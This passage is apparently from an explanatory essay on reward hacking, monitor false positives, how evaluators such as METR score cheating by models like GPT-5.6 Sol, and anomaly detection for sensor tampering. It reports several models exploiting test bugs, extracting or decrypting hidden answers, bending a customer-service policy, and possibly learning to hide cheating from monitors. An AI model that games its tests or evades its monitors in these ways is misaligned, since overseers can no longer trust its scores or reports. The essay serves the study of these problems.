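| Medical chat, final version | 75% | 48.1% |
| Biographies, final version | 68% | 32.2% |

The researchers had set the three coding probes for false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on other data. On the coding task, the most sensitive probe flagged nearly 40% of honest answers. A developer who measures a monitor's false-positive rate on one kind of work may therefore badly misjudge how much honest work it will flag on another.

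The strict settings had few false positives, but neither they nor penalties half the usual size prevented hacking. Heavy penalties can teach a model to avoid detection rather than stop hacking. Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe because it greatly reduced this risk, but they found no such benefit from screening with AI judges.

The recommendation is compatible with the finding that inaccurate monitors hurt performance, because the two studies make different comparisons. In the first, a monitor that flagged more honest work produced a weaker model than a monitor that flagged less. The follow-up is about how to set an imperfect monitor when the alternative is usually a model that hacks the reward. In every unmonitored run on the standard coding problems, the model learned to hack, and a model that replaces the tests largely stops learning to solve the problems.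 Losing a third of the honest runs can therefore do less harm than letting the hack spread.

If a task has no loophole, the same monitor only does harm. In the run where every flag was false, the flags also damaged the monitor, and its recall on known examples of hacking had dropped from 89% to 48% by the end of training. A developer who uses a sensitive monitor on every task causes this harm even on tasks that never needed protection.

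False positives can also make training collapse. Wong and colleagues saw this in 12 of 670 runs, most of which involved a monitor. Collapse was most common when the penalty rose with the monitor's score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer, and four of the ten runs with that set-up collapsed. The average penalty was close to the reward for a correct answer, so the model learned mainly from the monitor and hardly at all from whether its code worked. In the example Wong and colleagues describe, nearly all the flags were false and the model stopped attempting the tasks.

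The improved monitors worked better in the other two environments. The researchers made the monitors more sensitive, used easier problems, switched to a stronger AI judge and, with the probe, screened instead of penalising. In medical chat, these changes reduced hacking by about 22 to 23 points compared with no monitor, down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and didn't fall with the judge.

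In the biography environment, the best judge suppressed hacking completely, while the best probe reduced it by only 9 points. However, models trained with that judge were less factually correct, with an average score of 0.32 compared with 0.49 for models trained without the loophole.

Wong and colleagues conclude that "no intervention method fully mitigated reward hacking without impacting performance". Their conference abstract reports that the improved designs cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The later November version is more cautious, reporting that some of these designs reduced hacking to its level before training.

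Developers can also reduce their dependence on monitors by choosing easier problems. When Wong and colleagues raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49% by changing the training problems, only 60% of unmonitored coding runs learned to hack, and those that did began about 70 steps later on average. Easier problems give the model more chances to earn reward without hacking, and they don't require anyone to flag a run.

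### Penalties without false positives

The Countdown-Code experiments of March 2026 show what a penalty does when it never falls on honest work. Khalifa and colleagues used the Qwen2.5 model that had learned to cheat from a few bad examples. They gave each attempt a reward as follows, with a penalty *p* of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75:

- honest solution that passes the test: 1
- tampered attempt that passes the test: 1 − *p*
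- attempt that fails the test: 0

All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. The model's honest performance recovered and kept improving throughout training. Reward hacking also fell on other programming tasks as the penalty rose, from 38% to 15% on one standard set of problems and from 14% to 3% on a harder one.

Telling the model not to tamper reduced its honest performance much more. A strict warning in the prompt reduced that performance to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting also lowered performance early in training, and the model only partly recovered.

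The penalties preserved honest work partly because the researchers knew the true result of every attempt, so no honest attempt or innocent step was penalized over a wrong flag. The experiment supports penalties as a method but doesn't show that they are safe with an unreliable monitor. Similarly, the penalty in *Steering RL Training* did no visible harm with exact labels but did once the monitor started making mistakes.

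Khalifa and colleagues argue that developers don't need the true result for this method, only a detector for tampering. In their arithmetic task, a model can pass with a wrong answer only by changing the given numbers, the target or the test, and comparing files easily reveals such changes. In ordinary software work, the same comparison would flag many legitimate test edits. Even in the arithmetic task, it would penalise a model that changed the test but also solved the problem, whereas the formula above gives that model full reward.

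### From small models to frontier training

Small models are good for studying this mechanism because the arithmetic of GRPO doesn't depend on model size. A whole-run penalty will spread blame across a large model's run too if its developer assigns credit the same way. The problem could be worse for agents that work for hours, because a single flag on a long run would discourage far more legitimate work. In the LeetCode experiments, a flag covered an answer of at most 1,536 tokens.

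Small models also make it practical to repeat trials. A run in the first study took about three hours on four high-end graphics processors, and repeating each set-up ten times in the follow-up revealed failures that had not appeared in three runs. A developer is unlikely to repeat a full frontier training run ten times just to compare monitors.

The measured harm is much less likely to carry over to frontier training. Both studies by Wong and colleagues used one model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers also knew the loopholes and could identify hacking reliably. Frontier developers may face many unfamiliar kinds of reward hacking and have no exact labels for choosing a threshold. Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways during training and that probes for them may be harder to build. The 2.3-point advantage of screening and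 the 40% false-positive rate are therefore not guides to what a frontier developer should expect or choose.

Other research doesn't fill this gap. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained a model on long agent tasks with imperfect checking.

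The effect of wrong rewards can vary greatly between models. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, scoring 72% on a mathematics test compared with 76% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on the same test with entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. It may have improved partly because it had already seen the test questions. A method that tolerates many wrong flags with a Qwen model may therefore fail with another model.

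In their 2025 post, Wong and colleagues note that Anthropic's study of emergent misalignment also used penalties, which prevented the wider misbehaviour in a large model. But the Anthropic researchers used exact labels too, so their result doesn't show how much honest work a large model can lose to false positives before its performance suffers.

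## Scoring suspected cheating when a model is evaluated

A wrong flag during an evaluation changes the estimate of what the model can do, which people use to decide how to handle the model. The model can't learn anything from the flag, because developers are only measuring it. An evaluator who suspects cheating in a run can count the run as a failure, count it as a success or drop it from the results.

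Suppose a model makes ten attempts at some hard tasks. It solves four honestly, fails three and passes the other three by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the cheated runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluator drops them.

The evaluator wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if it couldn't cheat. Counting the three runs as failures assumes that it would have failed them all, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Dropping them assumes that the model would have done as well on those three attempts as on the other seven, which is doubtful because models tend to cheat on the tasks they find hardest.

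The best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. This takes time, though, and a capable model may find another loophole.

### METR's time horizon and its standard rule

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR estimates it by running the model on many software tasks and fitting a curve that relates its success rate to the human completion times.

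METR's standard rule is to mark cheating attempts as failures. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before changing any scores.

In November 2025 METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with and without counting reward hacking as failure. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 of them as reward hacking. Marking those 14 runs, fewer than 4% of the total, as failures lowered the estimated time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The top of the 95% confidence interval fell from 10 hours to 6.

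METR re-scored a run only if the cheating was unambiguous and had made the attempt look successful. Ambiguous runs kept their scores, so this procedure was more lenient than the conservative rule. An adjudicator who failed every flagged run would also have failed the 13 that the reviewers did not confirm.

The choice of scoring didn't affect METR's conclusion about this model. METR wanted to know whether another six months of development could produce AI systems that speed up AI research more than tenfold, or that can survive and copy themselves outside human control. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too low for either capability. When it counted the hacks as successes and also removed seven faulty tasks, the estimated horizon rose only to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours.

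### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the same choice made the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost unusable. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed.

In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A copied answer may be correct, but it makes the score misleading, because the evaluator wants to know whether the model can work out the answer itself.

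| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the difference to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you are in boots.

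A time horizon can change this much because it depends heavily on a few long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

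A simple version of the curve shows the effect. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of tasks that take a person *t* hours, its time horizon is

*t* × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*b*),

where *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max imply a value of about 0.82 for *b*. With that value, a model that succeeds on 40% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 10 hours, while one that succeeds on 90% has a horizon of about 230 hours.

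METR normally runs each task six times, so five tasks give 30 runs. Moving the success rate from 40% to 90% means changing the score of 15 of them. This is a rough illustration, since the real calculation uses every task in the suite, but a dispute over a small number of runs can change the estimated horizon from about a day of work to several weeks. At 90%, the model also succeeds too often for the evaluator to observe where its success rate falls to half, so the horizon is extrapolated far beyond the available tasks.

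Dropping the cheated runs makes this shortage of long tasks worse. The hardest tasks are often the longest, and if a model cheats in all six runs of a task, dropping those runs removes the task completely. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the remaining runs couldn't rule out a horizon of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also notes that agents had cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks.

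METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The two higher ones are well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. The lowest could be too high if reviewers missed some cheating, or too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly.

Some of this uncertainty has nothing to do with cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.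 For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to score cheating had about ten times as large an effect.

### Answers that did not exist

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a task in which an agent had to build a system for solving programming contest problems. In many runs, the agent wrongly assumed it had been given the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learned the behaviour by hacking rewards in training, but admitted that trying to read answers that don't exist may not really be cheating.

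One reason to count these runs is that the agent would probably have used the answers if they had been there. Whether it succeeded depended on how METR had set up the task, and someone studying the model's willingness to cheat would want to know that it tried. But the agent may have misunderstood the task, since programming tasks often come with example data and reading supplied files is a normal part of the work.

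The attempt also couldn't improve the agent's score. If the agent later solved the problems properly, its success was real, and marking the run as a failure would understate its ability. The run can therefore count as attempted cheating in a study of behaviour and as a success in a study of ability. METR's practice allows for this, because it excludes cheating attempts from its capability results only when they achieve a good score.

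METR treated another unclear case differently. In a machine learning task, it told models to use only a small set of operations. Many models used forbidden ones, and the scoring program often failed to detect this and gave them a high score. METR couldn't tell whether the models were cheating or had forgotten the instruction, so it left the task out of its count of reward hacking.

For someone measuring ability, the reason a model violated a restriction hardly matters. The restriction was part of the task, so a model that violated it hasn't shown that it can do the task. An evaluator should fail these runs even if the mistake was innocent, and can record the reason as unknown.

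### Telling reviewers what to flag

Evaluators can avoid some of these disputes by writing clearer rules. CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, published advice on this in late 2025. It found that AI reviewers worked best when each test had its own list of concrete examples of what to flag and what not to flag. The reviewers also made fewer mistakes when they knew the intended solution and whether the model had completed the task.

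CAISI started with AI reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, then narrowed the criteria after people checked the results. It also gave the same runs to several reviewers and looked for "threshold" cases on which they disagreed, which showed where a rule was unclear. CAISI kept using several reviewers in its final system, partly because their level of agreement indicates how much confidence to place in a verdict.

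The instructions to the model need the same care. In one cybersecurity test, an agent has to attack a program through a known weakness. CAISI had told agents not to look up information about the weakness, but it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable, since human researchers often do it. Under the new instructions, agents may use the source code but not published analyses or attack code, and they fail if they cause the required damage other than through that weakness. With instructions like these, the reviewers produced fewer false positives.

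By the same reasoning, METR could have told agents in the contest task that no answers were available and that they must not look for any. An agent that searched anyway would then clearly have broken a rule. But clear rules may help reviewers more than they prevent cheating. When METR told OpenAI's o3 on another task either not to cheat or to solve the problem in the intended way, the model still hacked the reward in most runs.

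CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare, and automatically marking them as failures when rule-breaking is common and affects many tasks. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol support marking runs as failures when cheating is common, because discarding every affected run would leave too little data. The results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are a reason for some caution about discarding runs even when cheating is rare, since a few runs can matter a lot if they come from long tasks.

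### Which choice is cautious

Marking doubtful runs as failures is the cautious choice when someone is deciding whether to trust a model with work. Suppose a company wants a model to repair its payment software without supervision. Wrongly failing some honest runs may keep a person supervising it longer than necessary, but that is usually a smaller loss than relying on broken repairs.

The same scoring can be incautious when an evaluator is deciding whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it could automate AI research or break into secure systems. The worse mistake here is to wrongly conclude that the model can't do something. Every run wrongly marked as a failure makes the model look less capable and therefore safer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard rule produced the most reassuring of the three figures.

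The break-even formula can express this reversal. Let *p* be the probability that the model could not have completed the task honestly. In a danger assessment, if wrongly failing a capable model is nine times as harmful as wrongly crediting an incapable one, the evaluator should mark a run as a failure only when *p* is above 90%. When the company is deciding whether to trust the model with its software, the ratio may be reversed, which would lower the threshold to 10%.

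Evaluators already make some allowances in the model's favour when they test for dangerous abilities. METR (2024) advised them to correct "spurious" failures, those that don't reflect a real limit on what the model can do, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success.

Cheating is harder to treat this way. A model that could have solved the task may cheat because it is quicker, and finding an exploit can take considerable skill. But a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do days of research when there is no answer to copy. If evaluators counted every such run as a success, the models that cheated most could appear the most capable. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would seem able to do nearly seven weeks of full-time work, which METR did not believe.

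An evaluator assessing danger should therefore ask which abilities each exploit demonstrates. If a model gets hold of hidden source code, that is little evidence of whether it can write the program, but it may be evidence that it can get around security measures. The evaluator can then score the run as inconclusive for programming ability and as a success for getting around security.

### Reporting a range

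People use the same evaluation for different decisions, so an evaluator should publish two scores, one counting all the suspect runs as failures and one counting them all as successes. In the example of ten attempts, the model would have solved between 40% and 70% if it had been unable to cheat, because each of the three disputed runs would have either succeeded or failed. The evaluator should also report how many runs were flagged, how many were confirmed, and which tasks they came from.

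For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both ends of the range led to the same conclusion. A range from 11 to 270 hours, however, settles little about whether a model is dangerous, because it includes the 20-hour level that METR had earlier used as a safe upper limit. The 270-hour figure also isn't a proper upper bound, because the test suite can't measure horizons that long.

A single figure would have been more misleading, though. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have seemed about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose estimated horizon was at least 16 hours. Readers would have had no reason to suspect that scoring cheating differently could reverse that order.

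Even a very wide range is enough for some decisions. A company that will hand over day-long tasks only to a model that nearly always completes them honestly can use the lower end. A horizon of 11.3 hours means the model fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so the company should refuse, however high the upper end is. Someone worried about danger has to use the upper end. If it is too high to rule out a serious risk, they need other evidence or should treat the model as possibly dangerous.

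METR relied on results from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This evidence is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark results, and cheating could have affected those too. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its report. According to METR, the review didn't change its conclusions.

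Evaluators can also try to narrow the range. They could start by closing the loopholes in the long tasks on which the model cheated and running those tasks again, since they have the largest effect on the result. Adding more long tasks would also help. METR's November 2026 update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Adding such tasks is expensive, because having two experts attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. People may also disagree about whether an open-ended task has been done well, which creates a new source of doubtful outcomes.

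A narrow range is reassuring only if the monitor and reviewers catch most of the cheating. Undetected cheating counts as success at both ends of the range, so a model that hides its cheating well could have a narrow range and an inflated score. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, but warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

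## Useful actions rejected because they are unfamiliar

Reviewers could recognise GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits by reading the record. But a capable system may succeed honestly by a method nobody has seen before, and an adjudicator may find this hard to tell from tampering, because in both cases the sensors show a good result without the usual reasons for one. The conservative rule then counts the honest success as a failure too.

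Any defence that recognises tampering by its strangeness is especially prone to rejecting useful but unfamiliar actions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to rely only on tampering being "weird", meaning that it produces good readings through a different mechanism than usual. A new and better way of guarding a diamond may be weird in the same sense.

### Looking for the normal reason

Christiano described ARC's method, mechanistic anomaly detection, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) in November 2022. For the SmartVault, the developers would first collect cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and actually does.

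Next, they would look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts images of the diamond in these cases. The predicted pattern is very specific, with millions of pixels forming a diamond, consistent views across several cameras, and little change over time. The explanation has to come from the predictor's own calculations. For example, the predictor may represent the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light into the cameras in the same way.

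When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, the developers check whether the same explanation still applies. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the robber chose a convincing fake. The original explanation relied on the diamond being undisturbed, so it no longer applies and the method flags the case.

Nobody could carry out this procedure on a large model when Christiano wrote the post. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and he thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible.

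### Why an honest innovation gets flagged

A predictor may have many reasons to expect a diamond, and the developers may not know which of them involve tampering. Even a carefully collected set of cases could include a little. Christiano's solution resembles the conservative rule. Suppose reason *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the training cases in which the diamond appears safe, and the developers believe that all the bad reasons together account for at most a share ε. A set of reasons could then be the complete set of good ones if

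sum of *p*ₖ over the set ≥ 1 − ε.

The developers treat a new case as abnormal if at least one set that meets this condition fails to explain it. The shares in this example are invented.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Result if ε = 1% | Result if ε = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 99.5% | Accepted | Accepted |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.4% | Flagged | Accepted |
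| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Flagged | Flagged |
| A new defence stops the thief | 0% | Flagged | Flagged |

When ε is 1%, the developers can't rule out that the guard is a bad reason, because they can explain more than 99% of the training cases without it. Lowering ε to 0.2% lets them rule that out for the guard, but no value of ε lets them do so for the new defence, because they can explain all the training cases without it.

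Christiano considered the first kind of false alarm mild and manageable. Developers could make ε smaller, or ask the AI for plans that succeed for a more typical mix of reasons. He thought the second kind, in which anomaly detection may work "too well", was much more severe. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the training cases, the detector may flag a clever defence against a robber as readily as it flags tampering.

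He gave three reasons to pursue the method anyway. The first was that a system barred from some new mechanisms could still outperform people and reduce serious risks. Its plans might even be too complicated for anyone to follow, as long as the diamond still appeared on camera for the normal reason. How much freedom this leaves the system depends on how its internal reasoning is organised.

The second was that some uses need only a warning. One is watching for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and later turns against its developers. A flag on unfamiliar behaviour could prompt closer oversight even if it didn't show whether the behaviour was bad. A warning helps less with the vault, where the AI has to be able to act in new situations.

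Christiano thought the most important reason was that developers might be able to fix the problem with a second sensor. If the diamond sits on a pressure plate, the camera and the plate ordinarily both give good readings because the diamond is there. A clever defence keeps the diamond safe in a different way, but the diamond being safe still causes both readings. A robber who tampers with both sensors produces the same readings without that common cause. The developers would therefore trace the two readings back to their most recent common cause, and accept the case if that cause is the diamond being safe.

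ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. In December 2022, ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* said that rejecting unusual cases "might be a serious problem". The post uses a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. If every glider in the training data formed by chance at the start, the explanation may include how gliders form as well as how they move. A detector that relies on this explanation may then reject a real glider made by a machine called a glider gun.

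Adding glider guns to the training data would solve this, but the developers may not be able to label them reliably. Guns might appear only in worlds with AI systems that could also fool the labellers. The same applies to the vault, because people need trustworthy examples of a new defence before they can teach a detector to accept it.

### What working detectors do with unfamiliar cases

Researchers have since built detectors that don't need a full explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start with a small set of trusted examples. They make many small changes to the model's internal settings and record how its errors change. If its errors on a new input rise and fall with its errors on the trusted examples, the model is probably handling both in the same way.

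This worked very well on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In language models, the detector ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one at least 98% of the time. But in a test on an image model, photographs from an unrelated collection also stood apart from the normal images, though they were only unfamiliar and nobody had tampered with them. Keenan and colleagues count detecting such inputs as a success, which is reasonable for an anomaly detector, but under the conservative rule it would cause false positives.

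They suggest choosing a threshold that flags, say, 5% of the trusted examples. Those examples are all familiar cases, so the detector could wrongly reject a far higher share of honest innovations. A developer could easily miss this and expect it to reject only 5% of honest work.

Unfamiliar honest cases may also make tampering harder to spot. Johnston and colleagues trained language models to answer some questions correctly and others by a faulty rule, depending on a name in the prompt. They built detectors from easy questions that the models answered correctly, then tested the detectors on hard ones. In a set of science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so the honest test cases were unfamiliar too. On one model, the detectors' average score was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. On questions about city populations,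 which had a similar shift in answers, the average was 0.91. Detectors can therefore work despite unfamiliar honest cases, and the shift may explain only part of the poor result on science questions.

### A strawberry made from scratch

The 2021 SmartVault report uses a strawberry to illustrate judging an object by its history. An AI creates the strawberry from scratch, and it may look, taste and nourish as well as one from a farm. But if people ask why it has these properties, they may get no answer they can understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest the best available answer might be that the atoms came together at random, or that something happened which the questioner can't grasp.

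Every step in a farm strawberry's origin can be explained. It came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI had done anything unusual. This history gives the owner a reason to trust the fruit without defining a strawberry atom by atom.

Christiano gave more examples in the gliders post. His method would accept a strawberry that a robot had picked from a field, though if no robot had ever picked one before, this would depend on solving the problem with unusual gliders. It would reject an atom-for-atom replica of a strawberry, as well as fruit from a plant grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genes, even though the plant had grown in the usual way.

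Christiano first thought that rejecting the replica was a flaw, but he came to think it was right. If he asked an AI to move him somewhere, he wouldn't want it to kill him and put a perfect copy at the destination. That is a good reason to care about a person's history, but a much weaker reason to care about a fruit's. Someone who wants a safe and tasty dessert, and can test the berries well enough, loses something if the rule rejects berries from the synthesised plant. How much the owner loses when the rule rejects an unfamiliar history therefore depends on whether they value the history itself or use it only as evidence about the result.

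### An unfamiliar defence in the SmartVault

Suppose a thief cuts through the vault's roof. The AI fills the room with thick fog and lowers the diamond into a locked compartment inside the pedestal. The thief can't find the diamond and leaves. Ninety seconds later, the AI clears the fog and raises the diamond.

The method is sound, but fog made the camera record only white for 90 seconds between two pictures of a diamond. In every ordinary case, the diamond stays in view. Someone could have used the fog to hide a swap, so the adjudicator puts the probability of tampering at 20%. The outcome counts as a failure because that probability is above the 1% threshold.

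A weight sensor under the diamond, on its own circuit, could provide some evidence. Suppose it recorded a steady weight throughout, as it would in every honest case and in half of all swaps. The probability of tampering falls to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%,

which is still too high. The owner then asks a jeweller to compare the tiny flaws inside the stone with a record made before the break-in. If the jeweller always recognises the real diamond and mistakes a fake for it one time in a hundred, a match brings the probability down to about 0.1%. The adjudicator can now accept the outcome. The jeweller's match alone would have been enough, since without the weight sensor the probability would still have been only about 0.25%.

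These figures assume that the weight sensor and the jeweller make mistakes independently, and that the AI can't influence the inspection. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* warns that the tampering may also affect the sensors that record a check. The jeweller should therefore bring their own instruments and report to the owner in person. Even this may not be enough against a system much more capable than people.

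The owner could also rehearse the method with a glass stone while people watch. A successful rehearsal would show that the compartment works, but not what happened during the real theft. Putting a camera in the compartment before the method is next needed would be more useful. If the adjudicator has to approve the plan in advance, the planner can include the camera and the jeweller's visit.

### Ingenuity before anyone has specified the intent

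In the fog case, nobody knows at first whether the diamond is real. In other cases the facts are clear, but people disagree about whether a surprising solution is acceptable. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on a catalogue of about 60 cases in which AI systems met the literal terms of a task without doing what the designer wanted.

In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead. In another, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, so the human judge thought it had succeeded.

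Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts but turned out to be pivotal. They place the two solutions on a spectrum and say they have no objective way to distinguish between the kinds of solution along it. Someone testing a learning algorithm might count the flipped block as a success, because the algorithm found a new way to earn its reward.

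Specifying the intent more fully makes the distinction much easier. The researchers could have required the red block to be the right way up, with its bottom face lined up with the top of the blue block. Flipping the block would then fail, however ingenious it was. Go already has complete rules for who wins, so AlphaGo's strange move needed no special approval.

A similar disagreement arose over Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In a simulated airline customer service test, the model had to follow a policy against changing the cheapest tickets. It got around the policy by cancelling a booking and making a new one, or by upgrading the ticket to a class that allowed changes. The test marked these answers as failures because the expected response was a refusal.

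Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented this as creative problem solving that the test did not anticipate. In the more detailed system card, Anthropic treated it as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the customer got a valid booking but the airline didn't get the restriction it presumably wanted. When Anthropic made clear that the policy was meant to prevent changes by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes.

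Whether an unfamiliar action is acceptable can also depend on the person's purpose. The Decoder reports that in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then downloaded and decrypted all 1,266 answers. A customer who only wanted the right answer might not mind, but doing this defeated the purpose of the test.

Developers can therefore avoid rejecting some honest innovations by stating more clearly what they want, but this won't settle every doubtful case. Even with a perfectly worded instruction to protect the diamond, the owner couldn't tell whether somebody had swapped it in the fog.

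### Results that anyone can check

Unfamiliar methods cause no problem when people can check the result without trusting how the AI found it. For example, if an AI model proves a long-standing conjecture by a method that no mathematician has tried, and writes the proof in the formal language Lean, a computer can check the proof.

A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps according to fixed rules. It accepts any valid step, even if no mathematician would have thought of it or nobody understands how the model reached it. An adjudicator therefore has no reason to reject an original proof for being strange.

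People must still trust that the formal statement matches the conjecture mathematicians meant and that the checker works correctly. An AI with access to the checking software could also tamper with it. But people can read the statement themselves and run a clean copy of the checker on their own computer, which is usually much easier than following a long, original proof.

Few real-world outcomes can be checked this completely. The checker has access to the whole proof, whereas the owner of the vault needs sensors to learn about the diamond. Some other computational results are nearly as easy to check, such as the factors of a large number, which anyone can multiply together. Developers can sometimes prove that a program meets a formal specification, but ordinary tests cover only a small share of its possible inputs. Whether a patient has recovered or a factory is safe depends on facts outside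 the computer. The jeweller's inspection is fairly close to an independent check, but it relies on a good earlier record of the stone and an honest jeweller.

### Delay and permanent loss

A defender of the conservative rule can reply that rejection only delays a good idea, because people can study the new method and accept it once they understand it. Christiano and colleagues rely on similar patience in the 2021 report, where they imagine people repeatedly handing difficult decisions to slightly later and wiser versions of themselves.

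Delay does little harm when the opportunity will still be there later and the fallback is nearly as good. A new way of compressing the vault's footage can probably wait a month. Once people have approved a method, developers could add examples of it to the trusted set of a detector like the one Keenan and colleagues built, so that the method no longer stood out. Occasional mistaken approvals might be tolerable, since their detector's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger it was supposed to catch.

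Some actions stop being useful if people wait until they understand them. The fog plan doesn't help once the thief has left with the diamond. If AlphaGo's developers had held back Move 37 until experts could explain it, the game would have been over. Christiano also notes that temporarily shutting down a suspicious AI could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations.

Delay can also do harm even when people eventually accept the idea. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, studying it for two years before using it means 2,000 people die whom it would have saved. The delay may still be the right decision if the treatment could do greater harm.

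Rejection becomes permanent if nobody returns to the idea or if it has no explanation people can follow. Penalizing the idea in training makes this more likely, because the system may never propose it again. Developers who expect to recover good ideas later need to keep a record of rejected ideas and pay people to study them.

Christiano doesn't estimate how much value these rejections lose, and no published study appears to have measured it, mainly because nobody learns what a rejected action would have achieved. In a simulation, researchers could run the rejected plans too. Christiano proposed a suitable one in 2022, a small grid containing movable rocks, two cameras and a diamond on a pressure plate. A robot has 200 steps to prepare before a robber wakes up. Researchers could leave every plan that traps the robber out of the training data, then count how often a detector rejects such plans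 and how many diamonds the robot loses by using its next choice instead.

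## Pressure toward plans that are easy to check

A system trained under the conservative rule may learn not to propose the SmartVault's fog plan. If unclear successes count as failures, training favours plans that can easily be shown not to involve tampering, even when a better plan exists.

### Two plans for the same theft

In this example with invented figures, the vault's AI learns from a long series of break-ins. It can lock every door or use the fog and the hidden compartment. It earns a reward of 1 for each success the adjudicator accepts and 0 otherwise. Neither plan involves tampering, but the adjudicator marks 30% of the fog plan's successes as failures because nobody can rule out a swap.

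| Plan | Diamonds saved per 100 break-ins | Share of successes flagged | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock every door | 80 | 2% | 78.4 |
| Fog and hidden compartment | 95 | 30% | 66.5 |

The system earns more reward by locking the doors than by using the fog plan, so training favours the locks. The owner then loses 20 diamonds in every 100 break-ins instead of 5. The fog plan would earn more only if the adjudicator marked less than about 17% of its successes as failures.

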